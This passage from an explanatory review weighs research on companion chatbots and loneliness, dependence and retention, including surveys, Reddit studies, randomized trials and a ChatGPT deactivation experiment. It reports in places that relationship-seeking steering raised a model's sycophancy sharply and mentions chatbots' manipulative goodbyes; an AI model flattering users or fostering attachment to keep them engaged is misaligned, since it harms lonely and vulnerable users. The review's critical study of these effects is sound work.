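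Dropout could create a false link between chatting and unhappiness if people who were both happy and heavy users were especially likely to drop out. If happiness and heavy use each affected dropout separately, they would not create much of a false link. Suppose there are 400 users, 100 in each of four groups (light and happy, light and unhappy, heavy and happy, heavy and unhappy), so that use and happiness are unrelated. If 40 of the light happy users return, along with 50 of the light unhappy, 20 of the heavy happy and 40 of the heavy unhappy, then 44% of the remaining light users are happy, compared with 33% of the remaining heavy users.

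Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction for this, which relies partly on how many tasks each person had completed on Prolific. The correction works best if that number affects who returns but is otherwise unrelated to wellbeing or social contact. People who spend a lot of time on surveys may well have less social contact, so the correction is probably imperfect.

### Heavy use and companionship use

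The same team's one-time survey gives results that seem to conflict. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. The team recruited these users in the same way and at around the same time as the panel, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

People who used Character.AI more intensively had higher wellbeing, by 0.27 for each standard deviation of intensity. But at any given intensity, people who used it mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than other users. Companionship was the main purpose for 11.8% of users, but 51% described their relationship with the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". If this larger group is counted as companionship users, the gap is 0.32.

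In the study, heavy companionship users were about as well off as light ones. Among users with other purposes, each standard deviation of intensity went with wellbeing 0.30 higher. Among companionship users, the figure was 0.30 − 0.31, or about zero. The gap between the two groups was wider among heavy users because heavier use went with higher wellbeing only among those with other purposes.

Among companionship users, wellbeing was 0.30 lower for each additional standard deviation of self-disclosure. One reason may be that people with serious troubles have more to confide. In the donated chats, 60.8% of the conversations with high self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

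The result most relevant to retention is that people who had used Character.AI for longer used it more intensively but had about the same wellbeing as newer users (a difference of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.08). If the app steadily helped or harmed everyone, we might expect wellbeing to vary with tenure. But if it slowly made half of its users unhappy and those people quit, the remaining long-term users would look as happy as newcomers, because the people it harmed would no longer be in the survey.

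Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they can't establish cause and effect. Their university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), was less careful, because a single survey can't show that anyone's loneliness got worse.

### Loneliness in four countries

Repeated surveys of the general public can better show whether social use of chatbots or loneliness comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They tested whether changes in people's social use of chatbots predicted changes in loneliness, and the reverse.

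Whether chatbot use predicted loneliness depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Dunn considers the first result more surprising. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she calls it "intuitive" that lonelier people turn to AI, and considers it more important that doing so may make them lonelier. Together, the two results suggest a loop in which loneliness and chatting increase each other. But the evidence for each half of the loop comes from a different measure. A single question about isolation probably varies more from month to month than a broad measure of connection, so it might reflect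 a real but short-lived effect of chatting, or passing troubles that make people both lonelier and keener to chat. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

### Replika users on Reddit

Researchers can also study what people post publicly, without surveying them. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a Reddit forum about Replika for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected everything these people posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither.

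The researchers used people's earlier posts to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, and compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users. Software classified whether each post showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thinking. Compared with the other groups, the share of Replika users' posts that sounded lonely rose by about half a percentage point, and the share that sounded suicidal rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The differences look much more alarming in relative terms, at 63% to 106% for loneliness.

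Most of the difference in loneliness arose because lonely-sounding posts became much less common in the comparison groups but barely changed in frequency among Replika users. The matching may have caused this. To resemble Replika users, some people in the comparison groups must have had an unusually lonely year, and people tend to return to their normal level afterward. If the Replika users had been lonely for much longer, that loneliness was already their normal level, and they would not be expected to show the same drop.

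The date of a user's first forum post is also a poor estimate of when they started using Replika, since they may have used it for months before posting. The researchers collected everyone's entire posting history, so the second year would include posts in the Replika forums, where people often explain why they wanted a companion. Replika users could sound lonelier in the second year simply because they had found a place to talk about their loneliness.

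Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. One man, who had lost his partner, chose a celebrity character on Character.AI as his girlfriend because she was positive like his partner. Someone in his position would probably write more about grief after joining a companion forum, whatever effect the chatbot had on him.

### How a bad year could produce the same results

That man's loss came before he started using the chatbot. Reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause, could produce nearly all of the correlations above.

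Suppose 1,000 users have the same wellbeing at a first survey, and chatting has no effect on any of them. During the next year, 300 lose a partner or a job. At the second survey, these 300 score 4 out of 7 for wellbeing and spend one hour a day with other people, while the other 700 score 5 and spend two hours. People who feel low are more likely to turn to a chatbot, so 60% of the 300 have become heavy users, compared with 30% of the 700.

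| At the second survey | Number of people | Average wellbeing | Average hours a day with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 390 | 4.54 | 1.54 |
| Light users | 610 | 4.80 | 1.80 |

The heavy users feel worse and see less of other people, and a researcher could easily mistake this for displacement. Adjusting for wellbeing at the first survey would not prevent the mistake, because everyone started at the same level. The chatbot could even be helping. If it raised every heavy user's wellbeing by 0.1, they would still score 0.16 lower than the light users.

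This example doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, since people might turn to them when lonely and then become lonelier as a result. Random assignment keeps loneliness from influencing who is assigned to use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used this method and found no significant overall effect on loneliness.

### Satisfied users with high scores for problematic use

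Researchers can ask users directly about dependence instead of wellbeing, and most who do so use scales of problematic use. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, gave such a scale to 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more.

Loneliness had no significant relationship with how often people chatted, and its correlation with session length was only 0.10. Scores for problematic use had correlations of about 0.3 with both the length and frequency of use. Personality and social life mattered more for loneliness, which was higher among people prone to worry and low mood and lower among those with more friends and relatives to rely on.

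The researchers then used a computer program to sort people into seven groups whose members gave similar answers. The last three columns of the table show how many standard deviations each group's average was from the average for all 404 people.

| Group | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | 0.19 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
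| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | 0.68 | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Lonely light users | 15% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | −0.27 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.31 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | −0.52 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.60 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

The fulfilled dependent users had the longest sessions and the highest scores for problematic use. They were also less lonely than average and reported that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. The lonely moderate users scored almost as high for problematic use, but they were among the loneliest people in the survey and preferred chatbots to people.

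These groups overlap. Liu and colleagues scored how well each person fit their own group compared with the next closest one. The average was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a typical person was about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own. A different method might have produced five groups or nine. But some people clearly combine high scores for problematic use with a fairly good social life.

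There are at least three possible explanations for these people. The scale may misclassify enthusiasm as a problem. They may be overusing something that still makes their lives better, like User B in the earlier example, who gained from most of her hour but not the last 15 minutes. Or the harm may not have appeared yet, because friends can take a year or two to stop calling. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, and testing the third would require following the same people for several years.

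### Looking for early signs

The study closest to doing this concerns general AI use rather than companion apps. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) recontacted people from a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. When the experiment ended in August 2024, participants answered questions about why they used AI. A year later, 114 of them completed a questionnaire on problematic use.

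People who had reported stronger motives of any kind for using AI scored higher on problematic use a year later. Each additional standard deviation of social motivation, such as wanting to relieve loneliness, was associated with a score about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale. For practical motivation, such as wanting to find information, the difference was a fifth of a point. The purpose of use seemed to matter more than its frequency. Emotional use accounted for 77% of the link between social motivation and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 22%.

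The result for emotional use may come partly from asking nearly the same question twice. The researchers counted people as using AI emotionally if they used it to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties, and the scale of problematic use also covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Someone who talks to ChatGPT when she feels anxious would score higher on both, even if she had no trouble stopping.

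The researchers also left out two of the scale's original questions because another part of their survey covered similar topics. One was about feeling anxious or irritable without access to AI, and the other about trying and failing to cut down. They added a question about becoming "fully absorbed". The two omitted questions come closest to measuring dependence. The added question is a weaker sign of it, because people can become fully absorbed in almost anything they enjoy.

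Few of the participants seem to have had a serious problem. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Most of the differences that the study predicts are between people who disagreed strongly with the statements and people who disagreed less strongly. The 35 people from the original experiment who did not complete the follow-up had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition, so the study may have lost some of those at greatest risk. Because Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, they can't show that it developed during the year.

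In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika for warning signs. They looked separately for behaviour that might indicate emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or leaving important decisions to the chatbot, and for evidence of harm, such as withdrawal from other people.

At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the chat histories, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%. About one in ten of the users' messages showed signs of overreliance, so an app that treated each sign as an emergency would interrupt many people who showed no evidence of harm. Harm may be more common than 10.5%, though, because people reading a transcript can see a harm, such as a user's sister no longer calling, only if the user mentions it.

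### People who say they are addicted

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. According to the University of British Columbia's summary, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), some people had become absorbed in role-play and fantasy worlds, others treated a chatbot as a close friend or partner, and a third type could not stop asking questions, with each answer leading to a new question. Only about 7% of the posts involved sexual or romantic fulfilment.

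People wrote that they could not stop thinking about the chatbot, that they felt anxious or upset when they tried to quit, and that their work, studies or relationships had suffered. One described chest pain when not chatting. Another described deleting the app and then reinstalling it. These accounts fit the definition of dependence much better than long sessions do, because they describe people who had decided to stop and could not.

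They also show that a chatbot can meet a real need in someone who feels unable to leave it. One user wondered why people had refused to show the kindness that a robot was offering, and taking the chatbot away would not make people kinder to this user.

The posts don't show how common any of this is, because the researchers selected them for their writers' worries about addiction. People who chat every evening and think nothing of it do not appear. No clinician assessed the writers, either. Some may call themselves addicted to a chatbot as loosely as others do to a television series, though chest pain and failing at work are harder to dismiss. The third type also shows that dependence need not involve companionship. In a company's retention records, a person who can't stop asking an assistant questions will look like a loyal user of a productivity tool.

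### When a questionnaire mistakes enthusiasm for addiction

AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, and some researchers think present evidence does not justify making it one. *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, a critique of research on ChatGPT addiction, counts at least four scales for measuring it, all of which follow the criteria for substance use disorders. It cautions that people have often reacted to new technologies with moral panic. It also argues that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of harm, including negative consequences and impaired control.

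Criteria written for drug addiction can mean something different when applied to a worthwhile activity. A person who thinks about heroin all day, uses it to change her mood and needs more than she used to is almost certainly in trouble. A novelist might think all day about a story she is writing with a chatbot, feel better after working on it and spend longer on it each week. She could truthfully agree with all three statements and not want to change anything.

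Averaging the answers makes this worse. Suppose a scale has ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5. The novelist gives a 5 to the four statements about absorption, preoccupation, mood and time spent, and a 1 to the rest. Another user gives a 5 to the four statements about lost sleep, neglected work, hiding her use from others and failing to cut down, and a 1 to the rest. Both average 2.6, although only the second user has described a problem.

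Even a fairly accurate scale would mislabel many people if dependence is uncommon. Suppose that 50 of an app's 1,000 users are dependent, and that a scale identifies 40 of them but also flags 15% of the other 950. It would flag about 143 people who are not dependent, so fewer than one in four of the people flagged would be dependent. A company could not responsibly cut users off based on such a score, though it might use the score to decide whom to ask further questions.

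Questionnaires can also miss people with a problem. A user who has lost touch with her sister but has never wanted to chat less would report no loss of control. The naive user in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, who is sure that she will quit tomorrow, would report none either. If a survey asks whether she could stop whenever she liked, she will sincerely say yes, and she may give the same answer a year later.

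## Experiments that give people a chatbot

When researchers randomly choose who talks to a chatbot, reverse causation can't explain the results, as it might in surveys. But most people in these trials had not sought out a companion. They typically talked to one for five or ten minutes a day and stopped within a month, so they were quite unlike someone who has talked to a companion every evening for a year.

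### Five doses of friendliness

After asking 2,028 British adults about their use of AI for company, Kirk and colleagues had them talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot's replies resembled those of someone seeking a friendship.

They did this by altering a model directly rather than by giving it written instructions. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, which they could add to the model's own as it worked. Adding it produced more humour, more talk of feelings, more interest in the user and even claims of lived experience, while subtracting it produced cold, formal replies. Each participant got one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), where 0 left the model as its developer had released it. In simulated tests, asking the steered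 model to behave differently had almost no effect, so participants could not easily override their assigned dose by asking.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates, and gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session study, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

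Kirk and colleagues placed 100 ordinary chatbot models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. Newer models were more relationship-seeking, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28.

### Less engaging, harder to part with

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (doses above 0) 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding versions (doses below 0). By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants judged the two kinds of chatbot about equally helpful throughout.

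By contrast, people became more reluctant to part with the chatbot. Each Friday, they rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warmer ones. At the end of the month, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to the relationship-avoiding versions. A single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

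Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues considered whether excitement was fading as it does in most human friendships, where people don't see it as a bad sign. In that case, they would have expected people to feel better understood as the weeks went on.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of around 0.5, while the largest dose, 1, put some people off. A company that adjusted its chatbot to maximise return visits would therefore probably stop well short of the most effusive version, at a level not far above that of the median 2025 model.

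Giving the chatbot a memory made no difference to how much participants liked it or to their emotional or social health. They did notice the memory, rating it at 84 out of 100 when the chatbot had one and 33 when it didn't. The trial therefore provides no evidence that a chatbot's stored knowledge of its user builds up value as a music listener's skill does, though four weeks of short conversations may be too brief a test.

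### A month later, no better off

Participants completed questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

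The interval for emotional health is narrow enough to exclude an average effect as large as the 0.09 standard deviations that Allcott and colleagues found when people cut down on social media. The result shows that a warm chatbot was no better or worse for people than a cold one. Because everyone in the four-week trial had a chatbot, the result does not show whether either kind was better than none.

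The topic of conversation did make a small difference. At the end of the month, people who discussed their feelings and personal problems scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than people who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only a single session, to find out whether this was a harm or a missed benefit. The policy group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the single-session group, while the emotional group scored about the same as it. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations could have spent the time on something that did them more good.

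Another possible explanation is that a paid daily routine with some mental exercise improves anyone's mood by about 0.09 standard deviations, and that talking to a chatbot about one's troubles removes most of that gain. Comparisons with the single-session group can't show which explanation is right because its members were not randomly chosen.

### Who wanted it more while liking it less

An average doesn't show whether people changed in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted two trend lines for each participant. One showed how much the participant liked the chatbot, and the other showed separation distress, which the researchers used as a measure of wanting.

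| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit a pattern that some theories of addiction predict, and Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of dependence forming. They express the effect of the chatbot's behaviour as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected. It was 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones, and also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither.

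The number is 1 divided by the difference in risk, so 23 means a difference of about 4 percentage points and 11 means about 9. Together with the odds ratios in the paper, these figures imply that the pattern appeared in very roughly 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding chatbot and 25% with a relationship-seeking one. For the combined comparison, the percentages are closer to 18% and 27%. Most people who showed the pattern with a warm, emotional chatbot would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one that talked about housing policy. It seems unlikely that roughly 18% of people became dependent on the cold chatbot.

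### Sad that it is over

The timing of the separation distress helps explain this. Most of the rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, participants knew the conversations would resume on Monday. On the fourth, they were over for good, so the same question was about a bigger loss.

Suppose a participant scores 40 in each of the first three weeks and 48 in the fourth. Her attachment may not have changed until the last week, but the best-fitting straight line through her scores rises by 2.4 points a week. If her liking for the chatbot fell even slightly over the month, she would be counted among the 23%.

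Everyone in the trial faced the ending, so it can't explain why people missed the warm versions more. That difference is good evidence that a friendlier chatbot creates more attachment. But sadness about losing something is different from a drive to use it, and people are also sad when a holiday ends. The women in the earlier examples showed that drive by opening the app when they had planned not to. Participants in this trial could not do that, because the researchers set the conversation times.

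Kirk and colleagues included one test of behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. The 44% who accepted had much higher separation distress than those who declined (66 compared with 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But relationship-seeking versions drew no more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye even to the coldest version. Of those people, 16% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, as in the experiments on manipulative goodbyes.

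The trial also paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks, and 91% of those who started stayed to the end. Kapex estimates that real companion apps retain 5–15% of users after 30 days. The trial's high completion rate reflects the pay and the researchers' reminders rather than the appeal of the chatbot.

An advantage of this design is that bored people stayed and kept giving ratings, so the fall in engagement that Kirk and colleagues found is a change within people, not a change in who was taking part. But the sample includes many people who would never have chosen to have a twentieth conversation.

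It is also unclear which part of the chatbot's behaviour people became attached to. Some of the attachment may have been to flattery rather than friendliness. In separate tests over a slightly wider range of doses, the steering vector raised the model's score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 37% to 89%.

### Replika against Wordle

Unlike the four-week trial, the Replika trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned some participants to an activity other than chatting. Guingrich and Graziano asked half of their 183 participants to chat with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The other half played New York Times word games, including Wordle and Connections. Word games are a good comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone or computer, with something new each day. Of the 183 participants,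 155 finished.

At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed an effect the size of those in the panel surveys, or even one several times larger. The trial is therefore good evidence that three weeks of Replika does not greatly change the average person's social life, but it does not rule out smaller changes.

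One difference appeared on days 7 and 14, when the Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the word-game group). It had disappeared by day 21. Chatting could have prompted people to seek out friends, or reminded them of something it could not provide.

People's own reports of benefit may also be unreliable. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better than other participants on an 18-question measure of social health. They may have noticed a real improvement that the questionnaire missed, or they may have given Replika credit because they liked it.

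Guingrich and Graziano contacted participants again four weeks after the study, when nobody was paying them to continue. Of the 65 people who replied in each group, 40 had kept playing the word games for at least a few days, compared with 14 who had kept using Replika. Twenty-six were still playing the games, and six were still using Replika. This suggests that Replika is less habit-forming than the word games.

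However, continued use is only a rough measure of habit. Someone who tries Wordle for three weeks and finds she likes it would keep playing even if her earlier games had no effect on her desire for the next one. The comparison of averages also doesn't rule out a strong habit in a few people. The six people still using Replika were about 9% of those who replied, which is within the range Kapex gives for retention after 30 days. Their experience matters most for the question of long-run retention, but six people are too few to analyse.

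In a longer trial, summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to use an assistant such as ChatGPT for social and emotional purposes for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. They also came to like spending time with other people more. These results better fit a distinction between attachment and dependence than the idea that attachment simply leads to dependence.

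### In the largest ChatGPT trial, people chose their own minutes

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the conditions that researchers randomise. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic they liked. They found no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

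The researchers also found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every condition. This finding is correlational, because the researchers asked for at least five minutes of use a day and let people decide whether to continue. Reverse causation could therefore explain it, as it could the survey results.

Few participants seem to have used the chatbot for much longer than the minimum. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports average use of 5.32 minutes a day. The trial therefore shows that the choice between text and voice makes little difference to people who use ChatGPT briefly. It can't show the effects of an hour a day, or even of five minutes, because it had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

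### A stranger beats a supportive chatbot

The woman in the opening example gave up calls to her sister, so for someone like her the most useful comparison is between a chatbot and a person. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues made this comparison in a trial of 296 first-semester university students, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

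Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence journal entry did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so coldness doesn't explain the result. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it.

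De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, raises two doubts about the comparison. The students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember previous days. He also notes that a fellow student can introduce you to other people, but this is a reason to expect the same result again, since a chatbot can't do that. Dunn cautions that students are surrounded by potential friends, so the results might be different for isolated older people.

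The conversations were also short, with students exchanging about eight to ten messages a day with either kind of partner, according to Gizmodo. Even this little contact with a stranger affected loneliness, but a chatbot might need more time to have an effect.

After the two weeks, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by the chatbot group and then the journaling group. The activity that reduced loneliness therefore had the best retention, as revealed preference would predict. But the chatbot and journaling had much the same effect on loneliness, and students were still more likely to continue with the chatbot. The chatbot may have been better for their mood, but a company that took its higher retention as evidence that it reduced loneliness more than journaling would have been wrong.

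### Fifteen minutes of relief

Users may still be right when they say that talking to a chatbot makes them feel less lonely. Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on chatbots' replies to goodbyes, tested this with Uguralp and other colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). They randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities and asked how lonely they felt before and after, on a 100-point scale.

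| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 34 | 27 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 43 | 33 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38 | 31 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 32 | 29 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41 | 46 |

Talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness by about 7 points, as did talking to a person. The fall after watching YouTube was not statistically significant, but that group had only 37 people, so a real fall of a few points would be hard to detect.

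The researchers recruited 601 people and excluded about half for failing a comprehension check. Most of those excluded had missed one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included them. A harder problem is that people who rate their loneliness before and after talking to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes can guess what the researchers hope to find. In a later experiment in the same series, participants rated their loneliness only afterwards, and the researchers still found a benefit. The chatbot seems to have reduced loneliness mainly because people felt heard.

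People also underestimated how much talking to the chatbot would help. They expected to score 44 on a measure of feeling lonely and disconnected, but scored 34 afterwards. Those who talked to a person instead predicted their feelings fairly accurately. If most newcomers are this pessimistic, some people who would benefit from a companion chatbot will never try one.

In another experiment, people talked to an AI companion every day for a week. The Journal of Consumer Research version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) describes the result as "momentary reductions in loneliness" after each use. In his review, De Freitas adds that these benefits did not accumulate from one session to the next.

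### Why relief tonight may not show up next month

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt right after a conversation. The longer trials mostly used questionnaires about how people generally feel, and gave them weeks apart.

If each conversation lowered loneliness by 7 points for two hours, the average reduction over 16 waking hours would be less than 1 point, or about 0.03 standard deviations on the scale that De Freitas and colleagues used. A simple trial would need roughly 35,000 people to detect that difference reliably, and the Replika trial had 155. In 404 Media's report on the human-peer trial, Li accepts that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot.

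Temporary relief, such as two easier hours each evening, may be well worth having. If wellbeing is partly a matter of how people feel from hour to hour, a year of slightly better evenings is a real benefit, even if people score the same on a questionnaire in December as they did in January.

Whether talking to a chatbot leaves someone better off depends on what the conversation replaces. Dunigan Folk, Dunn's co-author, told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than a human relationship. The woman in the opening example has gained two better hours if she would otherwise have watched television, but she may have given up a lasting improvement for a temporary one if she would have called her sister.

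Temporary relief could also be very good for retention. Suppose one app helps lonely people make friends within three months and then they no longer need it, while another makes them feel better only for the rest of the day. The second would keep more of its users for a year, although the first would have helped them more. Lasting relief doesn't always reduce retention, since the students who texted each other became less lonely and were also the most likely to continue. But people value friends for more than relief from loneliness, whereas someone who uses a chatbot only for that relief has less reason to return once they are no longer lonely.

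Some trials report larger gains. PsyPost describes an experiment in which college students who used Replika became less lonely and more socially confident than a comparison group. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students given a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general wellbeing, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students without it. Those without it received no alternative, so some of the benefit may have come from being given something that was supposed to help. PsyPost raises a similar concern about the Replika experiment. The Replika and human-peer trials, which gave everyone something to do each day, did not find that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than the alternatives. But a companion designed to improve wellbeing may also work better than one designed for conversation, and a few trials are not enough to tell which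 explanation is right.

### New users and the few who stay

Even a perfect trial of this kind would provide little evidence about people who have used a chatbot for years, because it would estimate the average effect on everyone given the chatbot, including the large majority who would otherwise have soon stopped using it.

Suppose researchers give a companion app to 100 people, of whom 8 would have chosen to keep it for a year. The table shows how two possible apps would affect wellbeing, in standard deviations.

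| | Effect on the 8 who would stay | Effect on the other 92 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| App that helps its long-term users | +0.50 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| App that harms its long-term users | −0.50 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

Both trials would find no effect. The first app is very good for the people who keep using it and a slight waste of time for everyone else, while the second is mildly amusing for most people and a serious problem for a few. Researchers could tell the two apps apart only if they could identify the 8 people in advance or followed everyone until it became clear who they were.

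The trial may also have been too short, and the chats too brief, to build a strong habit. In the earlier example, chatting for 45 minutes a day eventually built up a habit stock of 2,250. At the same rate of fading, a participant who chats for seven and a half minutes every weekday for four weeks would build up about 115, roughly a twentieth as much. If the habit becomes strong only at higher levels, nobody in the trial would reach them. Displacement may be slower still, since few friends or relatives would give up on someone within four weeks.

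Trials also take away much of the reason for using a companion. People who choose one can turn to it after an argument or on a sleepless night, when it may help most and may also be most likely to become a habit. A participant who talks about her feelings because the study requires it that day might get less relief than someone who needs to talk, and might also be at less risk of becoming dependent.

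About 4% of participants in the four-week trial, or around 80 people, already used AI for company every day. Dividing them between five doses would leave about 16 at each, too few to detect anything but a huge effect. To learn about long-standing users, researchers have to recruit them specifically and change something about their use, as a deactivation experiment with ChatGPT users did.

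## Experiments and events that take a chatbot away

Researchers can test how a chatbot affects its established users, the people retention figures describe, by paying a randomly chosen group of them to stop using it for a while. Economists call this a deactivation experiment.

Taking a chatbot away doesn't simply undo the effects of starting to use one. If the woman in the opening example lost her companion for two weeks, she might spend the evenings alone, because her sister stopped calling months ago. She would feel worse without the chatbot even if it was the reason the calls stopped. Someone with a harmful habit would also feel worse at first. Unhappiness during a short removal is therefore weak evidence that the product was good for people. Feeling better is stronger evidence against it, because lost friendships and broken habits would both tend to make people feel worse.

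### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. Because the comparison group also had to give up AI, the two groups should have had more similar expectations.

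A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's ChatGPT history, including messages sent from a phone. The researchers had to ask people whether they had used other assistants on their phones. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
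|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. The fall in loneliness was small. It would equal one point on the full UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, if scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, so a longer break might have had a larger effect.

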